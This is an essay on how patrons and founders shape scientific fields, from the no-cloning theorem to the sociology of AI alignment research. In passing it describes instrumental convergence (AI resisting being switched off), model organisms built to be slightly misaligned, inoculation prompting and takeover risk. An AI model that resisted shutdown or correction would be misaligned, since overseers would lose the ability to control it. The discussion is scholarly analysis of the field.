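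Rickles probably overstates the importance of these patrons in thinking that research on gravity would have been set back by decades without them. Hermann Bondi already led a group in London, and the US Air Force soon began to fund the subject. But the patrons achieved a lot with the money they gave. The aircraft maker Glenn L. Martin bought a founder's membership in the institute, which cost $5,000.

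### A faster-than-light telegraph and the no-cloning theorem

Jobs for American physicists became scarce around 1970. In May 1975 a group of them, many without secure posts, began meeting weekly at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to discuss Bell's theorem, which some hoped would explain telepathy. MIT News' *Hippie days* reports that leaders of the "human potential" self-help movement paid a few of them. Times Higher Education's *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, a review of the historian David Kaiser's 2011 book about the group, names Werner Erhard as one patron. The review adds that US security agencies also gave some money because they feared the Soviet Union was ahead in psychic spying.

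Nick Herbert, who belonged to the group, proposed a way to send messages faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled photons. If Alice measures hers with an upright filter, Bob's photon becomes either horizontal or vertical. If she tilts her filter by 45 degrees, his becomes diagonal. Bob cannot tell from a single photon which she did. But if a laser could make 100 exact copies of it, he could test them all with an upright filter. A horizontal or vertical photon would give 100 identical results, while a diagonal one would give about 50 of each. Bob would know at once what Alice had done, however far away she was.

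The flaw is that no machine can make exact copies of an unknown photon. Suppose a machine turns a horizontal photon, H, into HH and a vertical one, V, into VV. A diagonal photon is the superposition (H + V)/√2. In quantum mechanics a device acts on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine turns the diagonal photon into:

(HH + VV)/√2

Two real copies would instead be:

(H + V)/√2 × (H + V)/√2 = (HH + HV + VH + VV)/2

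Two real diagonal photons would give different results at an upright filter half the time, but the machine's two photons never do. This is the no-cloning theorem. It means Bob's 100 photons would always agree, whichever filter Alice used, so he would learn nothing. The theorem also matters for quantum cryptography because it stops an eavesdropper from copying photons that carry a secret key.

Herbert sent his paper to *Foundations of Physics*. Peres, one of the two referees, recalls in *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name* that he knew the paper was wrong but recommended it because he expected the search for the error to lead to progress. The other referee, Ghirardi, recommended rejection, and says in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013) that his report already contained the no-cloning theorem. The journal published Herbert's paper in 1982. That same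 year, William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, published the proof that made the theorem known.

Kaiser concludes that the group laid the groundwork for quantum information science. Schweber (2011), in a review of *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, agrees that Herbert's proposal led to the no-cloning theorem but thinks Kaiser exaggerates the group's role, since other physicists were working on Bell's theorem before 1975. Ortigoso (2017), in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, found that James Park had already published a complete proof of the no-cloning theorem in 1970. Only 11 later articles had cited Park's paper, and none of them mentioned the proof.

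Hardly anyone noticed Park's correct work, but Herbert's error made other physicists want to respond. His patrons deserve some credit for those responses, although they did not pay the physicists who wrote them. Patrons also supported Jack Sarfatti, another member, for years while he looked for ways to send signals faster than light. He later turned to UFOs, according to a review that Berfrois reprinted.

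### How funders build a field

When Open Philanthropy was deciding how to support AI safety, it wanted to know what earlier patrons had done. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) told the funder that the obvious methods often work. For a new academic field, these include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centers.

His most detailed case is bioethics. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, donors and public agencies spent roughly $10–20 million on it. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, and in 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did, and they often used a textbook by scholars from the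 Georgetown institute. The money was well timed because doctors had neglected the subject just as transplants and research scandals made it urgent.

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew much more slowly. Cryonicists freeze people who have died, hoping that future doctors can revive them. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology want to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Philanthropists kept both fields going, but Muehlhauser suggests that the fields' advocates made enemies of the scientists they most needed.

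1. They wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. Scientists in nearby fields resented the attention and wrongly suspected that large sums of money had followed it.
2. They dismissed the work of those scientists, who were cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other.
3. The scientists shut them out. By a cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed the rules of their societies to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the US government started a nanotechnology program in 2003, it largely left out Eric Drexler, who had founded the field.

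Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this mattered, since both fields may have stalled because their central claims are doubtful. That seems the likelier main cause, as nobody has revived a frozen person or built Drexler's machines. Yet Bahnson's institute also began with a doubtful claim and a patron who liked publicity, and it avoided stalling by printing a disclaimer, hiring respected physicists and dropping the claim.

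Muehlhauser skimmed many of his sources and chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety in 2016, so his report is a better source of ideas than of general rules. He also measures success by growth, which matters to funders but doesn't show that a field's ideas are correct.

### What separates the outcomes

Outside scrutiny helped most when a single argument could settle the question. Herbert's scheme depended on one step, and anyone who knew quantum mechanics could show that the step failed. Rhine's critics could show only that they had not found ESP in their own tests. Free-market economists' claims were even harder to check, because nobody could run the same country with and without central planning.

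Scrutiny also has to affect what the patron pays for. Babson and Bahnson wanted anti-gravity, but they let physicists work on something else and put up with being told they were wrong. Rhine's donors could read criticism of his work for thirty years, but they kept funding the same search. Luhnow changed his fund's direction to suit his own beliefs, and nobody on the staff could stop him.

Finally, researchers can give up an idea more easily if their jobs do not depend on it. Peter Higgs came to Chapel Hill in 1965 to study gravity, worked on particle physics there instead, and had no trouble continuing his career. A parapsychologist who decided that ESP does not exist would have had to find another profession. Success may partly explain this difference, because universities create jobs in subjects that are going well. But gravity was unfashionable when Bahnson started paying for it, and his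 researchers could find other work because they had trained as ordinary physicists.

Historians remember these few cases because something interesting happened. Most patrons of unpopular ideas probably got nothing for their money, and nobody has written their history.

### Alignment's early patrons

Two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, paid for Yudkowsky's institute (now MIRI) when it began in 2000. In 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered it $100,000 to match other people's donations, and by 2013 his foundation had given more than $1 million. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, put nearly $200,000 into a new center for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. By 2019 he had also given MIRI more than $600,000.

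Larger donations began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to the first round of grants, many of which went to university researchers.

Before its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy also had academics and its own technical advisers review several of MIRI's papers, and afterwards it wrote that it had strong reservations about the research. It gave far more the following year, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. In 2020 it gave another $7.7 million. Neither Babson nor Rhine's donors ever checked the work they funded so carefully. Even so, a reviewer who finds a theorem correct and original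 still can't tell whether it will help make a future AI safe.

### Universities have funders too

People who defend private patronage can point out that universities have fashions and funders too. Kaiser gives many examples in an interview with Carroll, *David Kaiser on Science, Money, and Power*. Galileo sold the telescope to the Venetian Senate as a military device, then moved to the Medici court, which paid him more and did not require him to teach. American universities came to depend on federal research contracts only during the Second World War, when the government wanted radar and bombs.

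Those contracts directly affected the study of gravity. In 1955 the head of physics at the University of Maryland complained that federal agencies mostly paid for short projects with some use in defense, which ruled out general relativity. Samuel Goudsmit proposed banning papers on it from *Physical Review*, and Wheeler had to intervene. Bahnson used his money to correct a mistake that both the government and a leading journal were making.

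Funding from rich individuals is not an argument against a field. The number of funders matters more. A physicist turned down by one agency could apply to another, and at least three foundations and a federal agency funded bioethics, so none of them could have ended it alone. The Volker Fund's staff had nobody to appeal to when Luhnow dismissed them. Alignment researchers have had several patrons since 2000, but for years after 2017 Open Philanthropy gave far more than any of the others.

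## How far alignment research resembles these schools

The history of founder-dominated schools, from Freud's to Rhine's, is limited evidence about alignment research, because the cases are few and were selected for their fame. Also, none of their founders had to deal with AI companies or with machines that do research. These differences are a weaker reason to discount the history, because some of them should strengthen the hold that alignment's founders have on the field.

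### What eight cases can show

Suppose six of the eight schools dropped their founders' core framing, counting the privately funded ones as a single case. If the eight were a random sample, the share of all such schools that dropped it could be well under half or nearly 100 percent, since the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 35 to 97 percent. If the true share were 35 percent, six or more schools in a random sample of eight would have dropped the framing only about one time in forty. If it were 97 percent, a result of six or fewer would be about as rare.

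The sample is not random either. Quarrels make better stories than agreement, so historians may be more likely to write about a school that broke with its founder than about one that kept the founder's framing. Nobody knows how much more likely, but if the ratio is three to one and half of all schools break with their founders, then three quarters of the schools in the history books, or six out of eight, will have done so.

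Information theory is the sort of case that lists of founder-dominated schools tend to omit. Claude Shannon chose its problem, its main terms and what would count as a solution, and engineers still use his framing. Hardly anyone calls them Shannon's school, because nobody had to break away from that framing. Hindsight also distorts the record. In 1980 a historian of AI would probably have listed neural networks, now the field's main method, among its dead ends.

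The cases also overlap. Computers helped displace behaviorism, challenged Chomsky's linguistics and drew students away from cybernetics, and all three schools were active during the same growth of American universities. If the eight cases contain only as much independent information as four, and three of the four dropped the framing, the interval widens to 19–99 percent. Frickel's warning to Muehlhauser that case studies do not produce general knowledge applies fully here.

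A single case can disprove a universal claim. The British analysts, for example, show that a school can divide over fundamentals without expelling anyone. A case can also reveal a mechanism to look for elsewhere, such as Freud's control of referrals. But these cases cannot provide a failure rate to apply to alignment research, so the comparison has to go feature by feature.

### The closest resemblances

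In spring 2022 a group at Princeton began to trace the origins of the ideas behind AI safety. Ahmed (2023), a member of the group, explains in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* that they first identified the research, fellowships and institutions that funders were paying for, then described the community that resulted. A newcomer might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, find people to discuss it with on a forum, and get a job through 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. The forums and 80,000 Hours have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A growing number of people enter the field without this background, but Ahmed says they still have to pass through institutions that the early culture shaped.

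That is a small canon with an efficient way of passing it on, much like Chicago's price theory course. But the group's method made it easy to find a close-knit community, since people with the same few funders tend to know each other. The group also began its work before ChatGPT brought many more people into the field.

Outside the community, the canon is much less familiar. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63 percent of the AI experts surveyed did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off. Experts who knew the concepts of the alignment literature were more worried, and the paper suggests that many skeptics disagree because they have not read it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read it. Calling critics uninformed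 is more polite than saying, as Freud did, that they are resisting the truth, and one can test it by giving them the literature, but it can also become an excuse for ignoring them.

Alignment researchers depend on private donors, as Rhine and the Volker Fund's economists did. According to Transformer, a close circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for many of the programs that train new researchers. Applications to one of these, MATS, have grown about twentyfold in three years. The donors therefore influence who enters the field as well as what people study. One large donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, gave generously to AI safety in 2022, then dissolved within a year when his exchange went bankrupt. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the Princeton group's full study, reports that the community was still thriving afterwards.

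The field's insularity is partly deliberate. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues, some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Transformer also reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, keep rediscovering existing methods. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) found that alignment researchers were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favored, as one would expect of people who talk mostly to each other.

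*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95 percent interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0 to 28 percent. This is weak evidence of insularity, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results, and one person coded all ten papers. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length, which Freud's case histories seldom did.

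Some evidence suggests that alignment research differs from these schools. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps collaborations in AI safety and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. A closed school would not have such links, although a few well-connected people can also spread the same assumptions to both universities and companies.

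### Five differences

Alignment has had several rival founders, which weakens the influence of each. A student who rejects Yudkowsky's approach can take up Christiano's or Stuart Russell's and still find a supervisor and a salary. But Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Christiano and Russell all took the central problem to be a very capable AI with the wrong goals. Newcomers can therefore choose among approaches to that problem, but have much less freedom to work on a different one. British psychoanalytic trainees who could choose between Melanie Klein and Anna Freud were in a similar position.

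Researchers can now experiment on the systems they worry about, which also weakens the founders' hold. For most of the field's history, nobody could test its main claims, much as nobody could test hidden variables before Bell. Researchers now build "model organisms", models they have deliberately made misaligned in small ways, and try out remedies on them. Some results have gone against early expectations. In 2019 leading AI researchers were still debating whether a machine could ever be made to understand human values, but language models seem to pick up much of that understanding from human writing. According to Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work.

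Researchers who run experiments still depend partly on the founders, because they have to decide what misalignment looks like before they can build a model that has it. Most of the founders' predictions about superhuman systems are also still untested. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said in early 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, so his description is already out of date for mathematics. Researchers may soon be able to test the founders' boldest claims, but only on systems that would be dangerous if those claims were right.

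Commercial laboratories employ much of the field. They weaken the founders' influence by giving researchers careers that do not depend on MIRI or on a donor's opinion of agent foundations, but they also gain power over those researchers as their employers. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would make the company look. Researchers avoided projects that they did not expect to pass this review. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. An AI company can also withhold its models, much as Freud could withhold patients from an analyst who disagreed with him, and Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models.

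Short deadlines strengthen the founders' influence. The leaders who answered a February 2026 survey gave a median date of 2033 for a 50 percent chance of AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. If they are right, the field cannot wait for its founders to retire, or take the 30 to 40 years that one commenter gave new fields to outgrow their founders' errors. Urgency also gives people a reason to skip slow forms of criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world, and that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

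Rapid growth can partly make up for this. If a field doubles in size every two years and nobody leaves, three quarters of its members after four years will have joined during that time. A commenter on Ahmed's article predicted in 2023 that newcomers from areas such as computer security would soon outnumber the veterans and change the community's character. Such a change depends on whether the newcomers bring their own ideas, as the outsiders in Azoulay and colleagues' study did, or learn the subject from the veterans.

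AI that does part of the research could either weaken or strengthen the founders' influence. Cheap AI labor would weaken it by letting people try ideas that no funder would pay a person to pursue. But copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so a laboratory that hands its research to thousands of them is much like a school whose members all took their first opinions from the founder. Unless the laboratory uses several quite different models, it will probably strengthen whatever assumptions its model learned, including any that came from the founders' writings.

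### What researchers now work on and believe

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual catalog of the field, gives a rough idea of where the work has gone. In it, *Theory* lists the theoretical papers, and *Evals* (2025) lists papers on testing models.

| Topic | Papers listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tests of what models can do or tend to do | 34 |
| Tests of how well models work on their own | 13 |
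| Tests of what models know about their own situation | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents | 6 |
| Agents that modify themselves | 4 |

The last three topics come most directly from MIRI's early program. Together they have 20 papers, compared with 58 for the three kinds of test. Counting papers undervalues theorists, who may work for years on one result, but these figures give little support to the idea that the founders' mathematics still dominates the field.

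Their list of problems has lasted better. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches current research to a list that David Dalrymple drew up in 2023. It counts 24 research agendas on the difficulty of specifying human values and six on goal-seeking systems' tendency to resist correction. The reviewers did the matching, so the researchers might describe their own work differently.

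Some new methods depend on assumptions that the founders would have rejected. In inoculation prompting, researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to misbehave in general. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the method, including that progress will be smooth, that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that training does not create hidden goal-seekers inside a model. Yudkowsky expected sudden progress and thought alignment was the harder problem. New students could adopt the newer assumptions just as uncritically.

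Governments have made the founders' central fear, losing control of AI, part of an ordinary engineering plan. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this risk as one of five topics under risk assessment. Its chapter on building safe systems covers specification, design and verification, as a plan for almost any machine might.

The most direct evidence of what people in the field believe is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the source of the 2033 estimate. The organizers of a private summit surveyed people due to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their estimates of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent. Such a wide range is hard to reconcile with a school that enforces a doctrine.

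The respondents also disagreed with the founders about priorities. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. Only 15 percent put technical safety research among the three areas most in need of more money and staff.

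The question was about where additional resources should go, so the leaders who gave these answers may still have feared misaligned AI but thought it already had its share. A critic in the comments said the organizers had chosen guests from one cluster of opinion, which he put at about 30 percent of thinking on the subject, and had encouraged them to read memos about human takeover beforehand. The organizers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter named five other groups with distinct views, including MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. If the critic is right about the guest list, opinion in the whole field is even more varied than the survey suggests.

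### A monoculture without a founder

AI research as a whole became narrower after its founders lost control of it. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, base this history on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers.

Early AI had rival founders who each led a school. John McCarthy relied on formal logic, Marvin Minsky on many simple modules working together, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on imitating how people solve problems. They had no agreed way to compare results, and McCarthy admitted that they tended to have "separate empires". ARPA, which paid for most of the work, let a small group of them help plan its program. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, recalled that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were "in". Having several founders therefore did not guarantee that anyone would test their ideas against each other.

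By 1985 funders had lost patience, and Allen Sears, a manager at the agency, proposed a competition in which research teams would run their programs on unseen data and the most accurate would win the grant. In the first contest, on speech recognition in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won easily, and the scores settled a dispute that researchers had argued over for years.

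Such tests, called benchmarks, spread through the field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. Its design was nearly the same as one from 1989, but it was far larger and ran on graphics chips. Publications on neural networks then grew rapidly, while work on the main alternatives stopped growing. Researchers found that the safest way to publish was to take the leading method and improve its score slightly. Companies such as Google had the data and computers to keep making the networks bigger. In a later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks and large networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and because nobody could explain how the networks worked, it became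 harder to judge research in any other way.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other famous champions of neural networks had argued for them since the 1980s without winning over most of the field. Other researchers followed when neural networks' benchmark scores improved. Koch and Peterson may exaggerate how much the field narrowed, because their publication data end in 2018 and a keyword search cannot measure variety within neural network research. The field also had a good reason to converge on neural networks, which worked and, as Koch and Peterson concede, have brought AI closer to its original goal. Even so, Koch and Peterson's history is strong evidence against the idea that a field without dominant founders will explore more widely.

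Alignment could narrow in the same way. If companies and funders come to judge alignment research by scores on standard tests, researchers will have good reason to improve the leading method and little reason to study anything the tests leave out. Tests can measure only existing systems and misbehavior that somebody has thought of, so questions about much more capable systems would be among the first that researchers neglect. Machine learning already had benchmarks in the 1990s and 2000s but kept more variety, partly because data and computing power were too scarce for any method to far outperform the others. Researchers also used standards besides accuracy, such as how few examples a program needed to learn from, and the first editor of the field's first journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluations as well as test results.
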